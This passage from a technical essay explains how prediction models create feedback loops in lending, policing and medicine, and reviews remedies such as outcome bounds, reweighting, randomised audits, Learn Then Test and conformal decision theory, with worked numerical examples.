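This falls as θ increases, so retraining pushes θ all the way to 5. The next round produces the same kind of data and the same θ. The model predicts a 99.3% chance of repayment for the applicants it accepts, all of whom do repay, so it looks very well calibrated. It predicts a 0.7% chance for the applicants it rejects, who would also all have repaid.

The population never responds to the model, so the sensitivity ε in the convergence theorem is zero. A single retraining would set θ to 0 if the lender could see every outcome, but sets it to the opposite end of the range when the lender sees outcomes only from accepted applicants. The cutoff is again the cause, because raising θ above zero by any amount removes 90% of the data. A lender with a cutoff therefore can't rely on the theorem, even if its decisions don't affect anyone's ability to repay.

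This worst case uses a very rigid model. It has no constant term, so it can raise its prediction for one type of applicant only by lowering it for the other. A model with a constant term could predict that everybody repays. The proof shows that the theory puts no useful limit on the error in general, but it doesn't show that real lenders come near this extreme.

### Putting bounds on the missing outcomes

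Valdrighi and colleagues' remedy uses the features of rejected applicants, which the lender does have. For each rejected applicant, the lender sets a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the chance of repayment, α. Bounds of 0 and 1 are always valid, and the lender can narrow them with better information.

Let ℓ₁ be the model's loss on an applicant who would repay and ℓ₀ its loss on the same applicant if they would default. The expected loss is

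ℓ₀ + α(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀)

This is a straight line in α, so its highest value between the two bounds must be at l or u. The method uses a smooth formula slightly above that highest value, with Δ = ℓ₁ − ℓ₀:

ℓ₀ + log(e^(lΔ) + e^(uΔ))

At each retraining, the lender minimises the actual loss on accepted applicants plus this worst-case loss on rejected ones.

To narrow the bounds, the lender assumes a limit on how much the chance of repayment can differ between similar applicants. Suppose accepted applicants with a credit score of 60 out of 100 repay 90% of the time, and that chance changes by at most half a percentage point for each point of credit score. Rejected applicants with a score of 50 would then repay between 85% and 95% of the time. If repayment doesn't depend on the model, the lender can also use accepted applicants from every earlier round. For a given model, this may narrow the bounds and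 cannot widen them.

In the long run, the method keeps the model within a distance of κ / (1 − η) of the stable model that complete data would produce. The ratio η is εβ/γ from the convergence theorem and must be below 1. The other quantity, κ, is the largest gap that one round of retraining can create. For a logistic model like the one in the example, each such gap is at most

(R/γ) × average of (1 − O)(u − l)

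where O is 1 for accepted applicants and 0 for rejected ones, R limits the size of the features and γ is the curvature of the loss. The guarantee is therefore strongest when the lender rejects few people, has narrow bounds for them and faces little feedback. It doesn't ensure that the model settles down, only that it stays within this distance.

A model can also be close to the right one and still lead to the wrong decisions. In the example where everybody repays, bounds of 0 and 1 give θ ≈ 0.105, however large B is. This is very near the correct value of 0, but the 90% now have a score of 47.4% and the lender still rejects them all. If the lender knew that at least 12% of rejected applicants would repay, the method would give θ = 0 and the lender would accept everybody. A little information about rejected applicants can therefore matter more than a lot about accepted ones.

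Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method in a lending simulation based on FICO credit scores, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. The lender approved applicants whose predicted chance of repaying was at least 50%. After each round, credit scores rose for people likely to repay and fell for the others, with bigger changes for people the model rated highly. The model had to give Black and white applicants similar average scores.

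The method performed almost as well as a lender that could see every outcome, and its model ended up closest to that lender's stable model. The average gap between the bounds for rejected applicants shrank to about 0.08. Training on accepted applicants alone did worse, and pooling three rounds of them barely helped. A standard correction that weights people by their chance of acceptance performed badly, perhaps because a cutoff gives rejected applicants no chance of acceptance. In runs with stronger feedback, another method, which fills in missing outcomes with the model's own predictions, performed as well as training on complete data despite ending up farther from the stable model, which suggests that distance from that model isn't a very good guide to performance.

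The main results assume that the lender knows a limit on how fast the chance of repayment can change. The lender can't learn this limit from accepted applicants alone, because two populations can behave identically above the cutoff and completely differently below it. In the simulation, the true limit was 0.15, and accepting 2,000 applicants at random gave an estimate of 0.287. With that estimate, the model ended up 0.363 from the stable one instead of 0.212, but its performance barely fell. The method can therefore work with a rough estimate, but to get one the lender must either have outside knowledge or make some loans that its model would have refused.

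### Patrols and recorded crime

In lending, the agent sees no outcome for the people it rejects. Predictive policing software has a similar problem. It uses crime records to decide which districts to patrol, and patrols add to the records of the districts they visit. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of coloured balls.

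The model has two districts, one police officer and an urn. The urn contains a red ball for every recorded crime in district A and a black ball for every recorded crime in district B. Each day, a ball is drawn at random, the officer patrols the district it represents, and the ball goes back into the urn. If the officer finds a crime, a new ball of the same colour is added.

If the two districts have the same crime rate, patrols should split evenly, but in the urn model their long-run split is a random draw from a beta distribution that depends only on the starting balls. With one ball of each colour, every split from 0% to 100% is equally likely. With 609 red balls and 379 black ones, patrols end up at roughly 62% and 38%. The officer cannot discover that the districts are alike, because the extra patrols keep producing extra records.

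If the rates differ even slightly, one district eventually gets all the patrols. Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. Starting from an even split, B produces 11/21 of new records, or 52.4%. That increases B's share of patrols, which further increases its share of records. Ensign and colleagues showed that B's share of patrols reaches 100% with probability 1, although B has only 52.4% of the crime.

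That result applies to the very long run. If the two districts' records start equal and grow at their average rates, B's record has to become about 30 billion times longer before B gets 90% of the patrols. For districts this similar, the practical danger is that an early imbalance persists. Patrols concentrate in one district faster when crime rates differ more and old records fade. Ensign and colleagues simulated two districts of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use and giving each ball in the urn a 1% chance of disappearing each day. Within 1,000 simulated days, nearly all patrols were going to the district with 56.7% of the crime.

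Their correction is to discard records in proportion to how often the officer visits. Suppose A gets 90% of patrols and both districts have a crime rate of 10%. Over 1,000 days, the officer records about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The software then discards 90% of A's records and 10% of B's, which leaves nine from each. In general, if x is A's share of patrols, the chance of adding a ball each day is

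- for A: x × λ_A × (1 − x)
- for B: (1 − x) × λ_B × x

where λ_A and λ_B are the crime rates. The factor x(1 − x) appears in both, so new balls arrive in the ratio of the true crime rates. Survey statisticians achieve the same thing by giving each observation a weight that is inversely proportional to its chance of selection.

The correction changes only the software's input data, so a police force could use it without access to the code. Ensign and colleagues tried it on PredPol, a commercial system that Los Angeles used at the time, in 300 simulated years of patrols. Without the correction, the share of patrols sent to each district varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct level. With it, the shares fluctuated around that level.

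The correction assumes that officers find crime at the true rate wherever they go. If they record a larger share of the crime in one district than in the other, the software will treat the difference in recording as a difference in crime. The correction also requires some patrols in every district, because weighting cannot recover data from places that officers never visit.

### When feedback reduces errors

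Some feedback corrects errors. The lender that wrongly approved a thousand applicants found out from their defaults and stopped. In the simplest kind of loop, each round multiplies the remaining error by a constant g. The error dies out if g is between −1 and 1, grows steadily if g is above 1, and swings back and forth by increasing amounts if g is below −1. The convergence theorem shows that the size of g is at most εβ/γ when the lender can see every outcome.

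Engineers call a loop *positive* if it reinforces a change and *negative* if it counteracts one. Pagan and colleagues caution that a negative loop may not be stable. The bank that offered payment holidays had a negative loop, for example, but retraining never settled. A positive loop can settle if its effects level off. Pagan and colleagues recommend looking at where the system ends up and whether that state is acceptable.

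They illustrate this with simulations of a platform that recommends one item to two groups of users. In a feature loop, the system initially underestimated the second group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, but accurate new data on what users clicked eventually removed the error. In a model loop, the system learned about the first group quickly but was wrong about the second for much longer. It improved only because random noise occasionally led it to show the item to someone in the second group. In a sampling loop, where people who received no recommendation left the platform, the second group shrank from 504 users to 89, and this outcome was also stable.

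Data that don't depend on the agent's decisions also help. Residents can report crimes no matter where officers patrol. If the software gives reported and discovered crimes equal weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula puts the busier Oakland district's share of patrols at about 60%, close to the correct 56.7%. With discovered crimes alone, the share is 100%. This assumes that residents everywhere report crime at the true rate. If patrols encourage people to report more, the reports become part of the feedback loop.

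The effect of the loop also depends on the agent's decision rule. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) describes a model that labels people in pictures as nurses or doctors, then trains on its own labels. The original data have twice as many nurses as doctors. If the model can't tell them apart in some pictures and always chooses the likelier label, it labels everybody in those pictures a nurse, and the imbalance grows with each round. If it labels a random two-thirds of them as nurses, the imbalance stays the same. Matching the proportions in the data therefore keeps the loop stable but doesn't correct the original imbalance. A lender with a cutoff is more like the model that always chooses the likelier label, because a small difference in scores can decide whether an applicant gets a loan.

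To correct mistaken rejections, an agent needs to take some of the actions that its model rejects. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) discusses an AI system in which a fast predictor scores proposed actions, and only those above a cutoff are carried out. The predictor then trains only on those actions, so one that it wrongly scores as worthless may keep being rejected. The paper recommends giving every proposed action some minimum probability of being carried out. Randomising among actions above the cutoff doesn't help, because those below it are still never carried out.

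*PinSieve* (2026) describes a working system that does something similar when checking the quality of online content. The system automatically passes items with low risk scores, but people audit some of them. Each audited item is weighted by the inverse of its chance of being audited, so if reviewers check one item in 50 at random and find three bad ones, they estimate that the system passed about 150 bad items. Audits are more expensive for a lender, because it has to make the loan to see the outcome. If a lender gains $100 on a good loan and loses $600 on a bad one, and its risk scores are right, it loses an average of $12 on a loan to an applicant with a score of 16% and $110 at a score of 30%. Checking for mistaken refusals is therefore fairly cheap near the cutoff and expensive far from it.

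Audits work only if the predictions don't influence the outcomes. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023) analyses websites that display an algorithm's estimate of a home's value. Buyers and sellers use the estimate as a starting point, so the sale price moves towards it. The sale then becomes training data for the next version of the algorithm. In the paper's model, the algorithm underestimates its own error, sellers rely on it too much, and prices can stop reflecting what buyers want. Data from Zillow, a property website, support the model's assumptions, but the paper does not show that prices have reached that state. If they had, an auditor could check every sale and still find that the estimates looked accurate. To measure the error, the auditor would need to know what the homes would have sold for if nobody had seen the estimates.

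## The view that a prediction does not tell an agent what to do

Even if a lender solved all these data problems and knew exactly how often each type of borrower had defaulted, it would know only what happened under its past terms and practices. Before acting, an agent needs to know what will happen if it acts. Critics who stress this difference, many of them medical statisticians, argue that even a perfect forecast can lead an agent to the wrong action.

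Let X be a person's features, A the action and Y the outcome. The two quantities are

- the forecast: E(Y | X)
- the result of acting: E(Y | do(A = a), X)

The notation do(A = a) means that somebody sets the action to a, whatever past practice would have been. The forecast is an average over the actions that people used to take:

E(Y | X) = Σ P_past(A = a | X) × E(Y | A = a, X)

If past practice changes, the forecast can become wrong even though nothing about the patients or the treatments has changed.

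In a well-known case, a model that predicted pneumonia patients' risk of death learned that those with asthma were at lower risk than others (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020, *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*). According to *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), this was because hospitals were more likely to put asthma patients in intensive care, where better treatment lowered their risk.

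Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 5% of asthma patients die if they get intensive care and 15% die if they don't, and that 90% got it in the past. The forecast is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 15% = 6%, which is perfectly calibrated as long as 90% still get intensive care. If other patients have a forecast of 9%, an agent that reserves intensive care for those above 8% will send the asthma patients to an ordinary ward, where 15% of them will die.

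The agent can't reliably fix this by comparing treated and untreated patients in the records. Doctors may have sent the sickest patients to intensive care for reasons they never wrote down, which would make intensive care look less useful than it is.

### Against Predictive Optimization

Wang and colleagues use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that predict a person's future with machine learning and use the prediction to make a decision about that person. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and studied eight in detail, including the COMPAS risk score used in US courts and the online lender Upstart. The first of their seven objections to such systems is the gap between prediction and intervention.

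A prediction of risk doesn't tell an agent whom to help, partly because people at equal risk don't benefit equally from help. A student might be likely to drop out because of poor grades or because of a planned move to another city, and tutoring will help only in the first case. Or suppose a lender can afford 1,000 payment holidays. One group of 1,000 borrowers has a default risk of 18%, which a holiday would cut to 17%. Another group of 1,000 has a risk of 15%, which a holiday would cut to 5%. An agent that helps the riskiest borrowers first prevents 10 defaults, when it could have prevented 100 by helping the second group.

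Predictions can also narrow the choice of actions. Wang and colleagues point out that locking people up fits a risk score more naturally than rehabilitation does, so officials may neglect other ways of getting defendants to court. The New York bail study, for example, compared ways of choosing whom to jail, so it doesn't show whether jail was the best way to prevent missed court dates.

"Against Predictive Optimization" concludes that predictive optimization is "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that developers should have to justify each system before using it. It reports at least partial evidence for all seven objections in all eight cases. But some of that evidence is circumstantial, partly because the companies disclose so little, and the review does not estimate how much harm each flaw causes. The findings are a good reason to ask developers harder questions, but a weaker reason to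 presume that a particular lender's cutoff does more harm than the loan officer it replaced.

### How a model can stay accurate while patients do worse

Monitoring a model's accuracy after launch can fail badly as a safeguard against these problems, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) showed in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. In their example, a hospital wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rates, and reserves the treatment for patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital treats the wrong patients.

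Suppose half of the patients have each type of tumour, and survival is as follows:

| Tumour | Survival with radiotherapy | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 20% |

The hospital used to treat everybody, so the model predicts six-month survival of 60% for patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% for those with fast-growing ones. With a cutoff at 50%, patients with fast-growing tumours lose their treatment and their survival falls to 20%. Out of every 1,000 patients, 400 now survive that long instead of 500.

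Medical researchers often judge a model by its area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it scores a randomly chosen survivor higher than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. In this example, the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, which makes the model look better, because the patients it rated as likely to die are now dying more often.

The opposite can happen too. If a hospital starts treating high-risk patients and the treatment works, they become harder to tell apart from everybody else and the AUC falls. An administrator who withdrew the model for poor performance would be withdrawing something that saved lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out what a change in AUC means in a simple setting where the model uses one yes-or-no feature and the hospital previously treated either everybody or nobody:

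| Before the model | With the model | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated nobody | Treats high-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |
| Treated everybody | Treats high-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| Treated nobody | Treats low-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| Treated everybody | Treats low-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |

They also ran numerical experiments and found harmful cases without extreme treatment effects, some with an AUC gain of more than 0.1. The problem therefore doesn't require bizarre assumptions, but the experiments don't measure how often it happens in real hospitals.

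Calibration is a better warning sign than AUC. A monitoring team should notice that patients with fast-growing tumours have a predicted survival of 40% but an actual survival of 20%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that, in the same simple setting, a model can be calibrated both before and after launch only if it changed nobody's treatment or changed it only for people on whom the treatment has no effect. So a loss of calibration is a sign that the model changed outcomes, but it would also appear if the model had saved lives.

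Regular retraining then stops the alarm. The new model predicts 20% survival for fast-growing tumours, the hospital still doesn't treat them, and 20% of those patients survive. The new model is performatively stable and perfectly calibrated, and it has a better AUC than the original, but 100 more patients in every 1,000 die within six months.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial to find out whether a model helps. The trial gives the model to a random selection of caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. A before-and-after comparison is cheaper, but other changes at the hospital can distort it.

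### A perfect reasoner with one wrong belief

A fixed cutoff is a crude way to use a forecast. A more sophisticated agent might consider how the forecast was produced and work out the effect of treatment itself. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Carcassi and Cinà, 2026) presents a mathematical model of such an agent, which could be a doctor or software.

Nyberg and colleagues open with the example of an oncologist who learns that a model predicts a patient has two months to live. If the patients in the training data had received minimal treatment, aggressive treatment might extend the patient's life. If they had already received the heaviest treatment available, palliative care would be kinder. The right action depends on how those patients were treated, which the prediction leaves out. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues had already made this argument in *The risks of risk assessment*, and Nyberg and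 colleagues set out to quantify it.

In the first step, the agent starts with beliefs about the patient population, past treatment and the strength of the treatment. It sees a new patient's features and the model's prediction, and updates all these beliefs by Bayes' rule. In the second step, it uses the updated beliefs to estimate how much the treatment would help this patient, and treats if the estimated benefit is above a threshold.

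The simulated world is simple. Patients weigh 80 kg on average, and past doctors gave each one a dose of about an eighth of body weight plus two units. Survival in months is

Y = 12 − 0.1 × weight + 1 × dose + a little noise

The prediction model is a straight line fitted to 1,000 past patients, using only their weight. The agent chooses between 10 and 20 units, and gives the higher dose only if it expects that dose to add at least five months of survival. The true gain is ten months, so the higher dose is always right.

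Nyberg and colleagues changed one of the agent's starting beliefs at a time and compared its results with and without the model. When the agent was wrong only about the strength of the treatment, it could work backwards from predicted survival to the true effect, and its patients did better with the model. When it was wrong about past doses, or about past patients' weights or average outcomes, the prediction could make its decisions worse than they would have been without the model.

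A simplified calculation shows why. An 80 kg patient in the training data typically got 12 units and survived about 16 months. Suppose the agent is wrongly certain that such patients got 25 units. Without the drug, they would survive 12 − 8 = 4 months, so the agent attributes the other 12 months to the 25 units, or 0.48 months per unit. Ten more units would then add only 4.8 months, just short of the threshold, so the agent gives the lower dose and the patient loses ten months of life. Without the prediction, the agent would have kept its correct belief that each unit adds a month and given the higher dose. The agents in the simulation could also revise their belief about past doses, which reduces the error but doesn't always prevent it.

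The setting is artificial, with a linear model, one patient feature and an agent that reasons flawlessly, and some of the mistaken beliefs were far from the truth. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a smarter agent will make up for information missing from a prediction. The agent went wrong because it relied on the prediction and reasoned correctly from a false premise. Nyberg and colleagues recommend thorough documentation and training for users. For a language-model agent that calls a credit model, the equivalent would be a tool description that states the interest rates and loan sizes behind the 12%.

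### Retraining after the agent has acted

A model that people trust can also corrupt the data used to train its next version. Adam and colleagues simulated this with records of 31,269 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, in which about 10% of patients died. They assumed that a doctor who believed a false prediction of death would switch the patient to palliative care, and the patient would then die. When the model wrongly predicted that a survivor would die, the simulation changed the record to a death with a probability equal to the doctors' trust in the model. They then trained the model on the altered records.

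In one test, the researchers set the model's cutoff so that it would wrongly flag 20% of survivors, and reset the cutoff after each update. The false-alarm rate on untouched test data kept rising over 50 updates, while the AUC barely changed. The model still ranked patients in much the same order, but the altered records had shifted the cutoff to the wrong place. In another test, which followed the hospital's data from year to year, updating the model worked better than leaving it unchanged when there was no feedback. With feedback, a model trained on 1996 and 1997 data and never updated did better than one that was constantly updated.

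This is a worst-case analysis, as Adam and colleagues say, because every simulated patient whose doctor believed a false alarm died. False alarms generally rose more slowly when the simulated doctors sometimes ignored the model. The best practical remedy was to drop all flagged patients from the new training data.

Successful interventions can distort the training data in the opposite way. Suppose 30% of patients with a certain pattern of test results would normally die. A model flags them, doctors intervene, and only 10% die. The pattern now looks fairly safe in the hospital's records. A model retrained on those records gives these patients a low risk score, and if doctors respond by relaxing their care, the death rate rises again.

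Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, call the change in the record a "label inversion". They simulated it with data on 130,000 patients from Mount Sinai in New York and the Boston hospital. In the main experiment, they divided the Boston records into ten equal periods and trained a model on one period to predict death after admission to intensive care. They simulated the model's use in the next period by changing a fixed share of the correctly predicted deaths to survivals, then retrained it and repeated the process. They always set the cutoff to catch 90% of deaths.

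Even when doctors prevented only 5% of the correctly predicted deaths, retraining the model once cut its AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. Its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged, fell from 44% to 27%. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk. In the published version of the study, specificity fell by between 9% and 39% of its original value after one retraining, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

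The few patients saved may not explain all of the damage to the model, because the simulation also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated as safe would die of neglect. If a tenth of patients die, the doctors save about 45 of every 10,000 patients and about 40 die of neglect. Those 40 looked safe, so a model that has to catch 90% of all deaths must flag many more survivors to include them. Vaid and colleagues report that retraining can impair a model even when there is little or no neglect, but their headline figures probably overstate the effect of saving patients alone.

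They also simulated one model that predicted kidney injury and another that predicted death. When doctors used the first to prevent kidney injury, some patients who would have died from the injury's consequences survived. At a 50% success rate, 185 of the 1,074 deaths in the training data for a new mortality model became survivals, and the new model's specificity fell from 63% to 54%. In another simulation, the hospital used both models at once, and acting on one model's prediction changed the patient's condition and made the other model's prediction out of date. When doctors acted on 75% of correct warnings, 6,962 of the mortality model's 23,053 predictions (30%) became invalid.

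Dropping the treated patients, or adding a feature that marks them, only partly repaired the damage. Both remedies also require the hospital to record which predictions its doctors acted on. Software that takes the action itself could keep this log more easily than a busy doctor. Models that diagnose an existing condition avoid label inversion, because later treatment can't change what the patient already had. In the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, Vaid says the findings apply to predictive models in general. A bank that phones risky borrowers and helps them avoid default would create the same misleading records.

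### When a forecast is enough

The usual reply is that some decisions, like whether to carry an umbrella, need only a forecast. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues gave the real example of knee and hip replacements. An operation is largely wasted on a patient who dies within a year, so they proposed using predicted mortality to decide who gets surgery. Replacing the riskiest 10% of recipients with lower-risk patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year, but it would also delay surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year.

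Wang and colleagues object that this delays about four useful operations for each futile one it avoids. That objection is weak if the number of operations is fixed, because another patient gets each of those operations instead. Their better objection is that the model predicts who will survive but not who will benefit. A high-risk patient in severe pain may gain more from a new hip than a healthier patient with a mild limp.

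The argument for relying on a calibrated model uses the same score to calculate every action's expected payoff, but the chance of the bad outcome, p(a), may depend on the action a. Both sides' examples suggest that a forecast is enough to choose an action if the agent knows the payoffs and, for each action, either p(a) equals the forecast or the payoff doesn't depend on the outcome.

| Decision | Is a forecast enough? |
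|---|---|
| Carry an umbrella | Yes. The chance of rain is the same either way. |
| Approve or decline a loan on fixed terms | Yes, if the forecast comes from comparable loans on those terms. Declining earns nothing whether or not the applicant would have repaid. |
| Replace a hip | Not by itself. The benefit varies between patients with the same risk of death. |
| Choose an interest rate | No. The rate changes the chance of default. |
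| Give radiotherapy | No. The purpose is to change the chance of survival. |

The test also explains why van Amsterdam and colleagues' theorem about calibration doesn't make weather forecasts useless. A forecast that stays calibrated after people start acting on it is ideal for deciding whether to carry an umbrella, even though it is no use for changing the weather. In medicine, however, the doctor usually wants to change the predicted outcome.

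Wang and colleagues say they have found no real problem in which an agent could identify the best intervention without a causal model. This is consistent with the table, because their claim concerns the best of all possible interventions. A lender that could offer a smaller loan, a lower rate or a payment holiday as well as its standard loan would need a separate estimate of default risk for each. An agent with more options therefore needs more than a forecast, so a single score is inadequate for language-model agents, which appeal to lenders because they are flexible.

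The lender could estimate those effects by offering randomly chosen terms to similar borrowers and comparing their default rates. Wang and colleagues note that the results might take years.

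## The view that agents should carry a prediction's uncertainty into the action

A lender can't stop lending for years while it waits for trial results, so it has to act on scores that may be wrong. Several research groups argue that the agent should at least account for how wrong a score may be. They propose giving each score a range, such as 6% to 18%, or a guarantee about how often a particular decision rule makes mistakes. The agent then acts more cautiously when the range is wide or the guarantee is weak. For a lender, that could mean offering a smaller loan, asking for more documents, passing the file to a person or declining.

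### Chance and ignorance

Statisticians distinguish *aleatoric* uncertainty, which is about a chance event, from *epistemic* uncertainty, which is about the model. More data will reduce epistemic uncertainty but won't remove aleatoric uncertainty.

Two groups of 1,000 applicants might all have a score of 12%. The lender has made thousands of loans to people like the first group, and 12% of them defaulted. It has hardly any data on people like the second group, and thinks their default rate is equally likely to be 6% or 18%. With the usual $100 gain and $600 loss, the expected profit is $16 a loan in both groups.

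The total for the second group is much more uncertain, though. Lending to the whole first group should earn about $16,000, give or take $7,000. Lending to the whole second group will either earn about $58,000 or lose about $26,000, because the same error affects every loan.

Only the second group gives the lender a reason to collect more repayment data. If it knew the true rate, it would lend at 6% and decline at 18%, earning an average of $29 per applicant, which is $13 more than it earns by lending without knowing the rate. It could get most of this information by making 100 loans and waiting, since 6 defaults would point clearly to the lower rate and 18 to the higher one. More records on the first group would just confirm the 12%. Adding a new input to the model, such as rent history, might still separate the safer applicants in that group from the riskier ones.

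A lender that cares only about average profit and has to decide today should lend to both groups. To decline anybody, it needs a reason beyond uncertainty, such as being unable to survive a $26,000 loss or being able to find out more before it commits.

Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Origins of Stochasticity* that the two-way split is too crude for language models. They trace a model's uncertainty to four sources: the prompt, the model's parameters, the probabilities it assigns to each next word, and the procedure that picks words from those probabilities. They also compared 21 ways of measuring uncertainty. The results depended on the task, but the two best methods overall involved asking the model the same question several times and checking how well its answers agreed.

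### Learn Then Test

An agent can use a score safely without trusting it as a probability. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, proposed choosing the agent's cutoff by statistical testing on cases that played no part in training the model. The user picks two numbers beforehand. One is α, the highest acceptable error rate. The other is δ, the acceptable chance that the method approves a cutoff that breaks this limit. If R is the true error rate of the chosen cutoff, the guarantee is

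P(R ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

Imagine a lender that wants no more than 10% of its approved loans to default, and sets δ at 10% as well. It lists some possible cutoffs from strictest to loosest. For each one, it counts the N past loans that the cutoff would have approved and the K of them that defaulted. It then works out how likely it would be to see so few defaults if the true rate were exactly 10%:

p = Σ (from k = 0 to K) C(N, k) × α^k × (1 − α)^(N − k)

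C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k loans from N. A cutoff passes if p is at most δ. The lender works down the list and stops at the first cutoff that fails.

| Approve scores below | Loans | Defaults | Observed default rate | p | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 200 | 8 | 4.0% | 0.1% | Pass |
| 8% | 400 | 28 | 7.0% | 2.3% | Pass |
| 10% | 500 | 44 | 8.8% | 21% | Fail |

The lender therefore approves scores below 8%. If it had simply picked the loosest cutoff with an observed default rate under 10%, it would have chosen the last row. But even if the true default rate at that cutoff were 10%, there would be a one-in-five chance of seeing 44 defaults or fewer.

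Testing many cutoffs normally requires a stricter pass mark, since each test is another chance for a bad cutoff to pass by luck. Testing them in a fixed order removes that need, because the lender can approve a bad cutoff only if the first bad one on its list passes, and the chance of that is at most δ. The lender must choose the order before looking at the test data.

If even the strictest cutoff fails, the method returns nothing and the agent has to fall back on some safe action. This is bound to happen with small samples. Even if none of the test loans defaulted, the lender would need at least log δ / log(1 − α) test loans, which is 22 for a limit of 10%, 45 for 5% and 230 for 1%.

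Selective labels also restrict the method. A lender can use it to justify a stricter cutoff than its current one, but has no test data for a looser one.

### How often simple cutoffs fail

In *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, Messoudi and Mansar (2026) tested the method on the small, quick decisions that language-model agents make all the time. System One models, a recent type of model, return a score for a decision instead of writing text. Setting the cutoff equal to the acceptable risk relies on these scores being calibrated probabilities, as the models' developers advertise.

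The six datasets covered content moderation, attacks on AI agents, and document search. In each, the agent chose between a useful action, such as allowing a message, and a safe fallback, such as blocking it. The risk was the share of useful actions that were mistakes, for example the share of allowed messages that were harmful. Messoudi and Mansar paired the datasets with System One models and some more conventional ones, then tested each of the 47 pairs at six risk limits from 5% to 50%, for a total of 282 settings.

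| How the agent chose its cutoff | Settings with a measured risk | Over the limit | Average excess (points) | Largest excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set it equal to the risk limit | 250 | 42.0% | 7.1 | 73.3 |
| Took the most useful cutoff that met the limit on past data | 209 | 51.7% | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Learn Then Test | 153 | 7.8% | 0.1 | 3.5 |

The two simple rules broke the limit about half the time. The second rule broke it more often but by much less, because it picks cutoffs that only just met the limit on past data, and chance variation in new data pushes many of them over.

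Learn Then Test's record is partly due to its returning no cutoff in 129 of the 282 settings. At the 5% limit, it returned a cutoff for only 10 of the 47 pairs. Still, counting every setting, including those with no cutoff or no measurable risk, it broke the limit 4% of the time, compared with 37% and 38% for the simple rules.

Learn Then Test was not always the more cautious method. In one test on a moderation dataset, with a model called Jev, at most 15% of the prompts let through could be harmful. Setting the cutoff at 15% let through 69% of the harmless prompts, and the harmful share was less than half the limit. Learn Then Test let through 97% of the harmless prompts and stayed within the limit, with a harmful share of 12.8%.

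A model's calibration was a poor guide to whether an agent could use it. On one document-search dataset, the calibration error of a small model called Kev rose from 0.05 to 0.16 after extra training. But Kev also became much better at telling relevant documents from irrelevant ones, and Learn Then Test found a usable cutoff at the 15% limit only after the training.

A second study, *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026), found an even larger gap in how often cutoffs reached their target accuracy on data from the same population. Cutoffs chosen from observed accuracy alone fell short in 147 of 190 evaluations. Cutoffs chosen with Learn Then Test reached the target in all 190.

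### Adjusting caution after each loss

Learn Then Test sets a cutoff once and assumes that future cases will resemble the test data. *Conformal decision theory*, which Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, introduced, drops that assumption. The agent has a single dial, λ, that runs from cautious to aggressive. After each round it observes its loss ℓ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and turns the dial:

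λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η × (ε − ℓ(t))

ε is the target loss, and η sets how far the dial moves. The agent becomes more cautious when the loss is above the target and bolder when it is below.

For example, a lender that makes one-month loans knows each month's default rate before it sets the next month's cutoff. The dial is the cutoff, which starts at 14%. The target default rate is 10% and η is 0.25. If 18% of the first month's loans default, the cutoff falls by a quarter of the eight-point excess, to 12%. If 6% default in the second month, the cutoff rises to 13%.

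The proof is short. Adding up all the dial movements so far and rearranging gives

average loss = ε + (λ(1) − λ(t+1)) / (η × t)

So the average loss can be above the target only if the dial is lower than where it started. If there is a limit to how far the dial can fall, the excess must shrink towards zero as t grows. The limit comes from the method's one real assumption, that some setting λ_safe is cautious enough to bring the average loss down to the target within K rounds. Once the dial drops below that setting, losses fall and it stops sinking. The average loss is then at most

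ε + ((λ(1) − λ_safe) / η + K) / t

This holds for any sequence of events, including a recession or an adversary who picks the worst possible applicants.

A cutoff of zero is safe for the lender, because it then makes no loans and has no defaults. K is 1, and the bound is 10% + 1.56/t. This guarantees only that the average monthly default rate is at most 23% after a year and 11.3% after ten years. The guarantee is much more useful to agents that get feedback quickly, such as a robot that adjusts its course at every step.

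Lekeufack and colleagues tested such a robot in simulation, using recordings of real pedestrians at a busy crossing. The target was an average distance of at least two metres from the nearest person. A planner that ignored people crossed in 8.6 seconds but hit somebody. An always cautious planner hit nobody but never got across. With a large enough η, the conformal method crossed in 16 to 17 seconds without collisions.

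With a smaller η, the robot hit somebody, even though its average distance from the nearest person was 3.3 metres, which comfortably met the target. An average over time can hide a single collision, so a developer who wants no collisions needs a loss that measures them.

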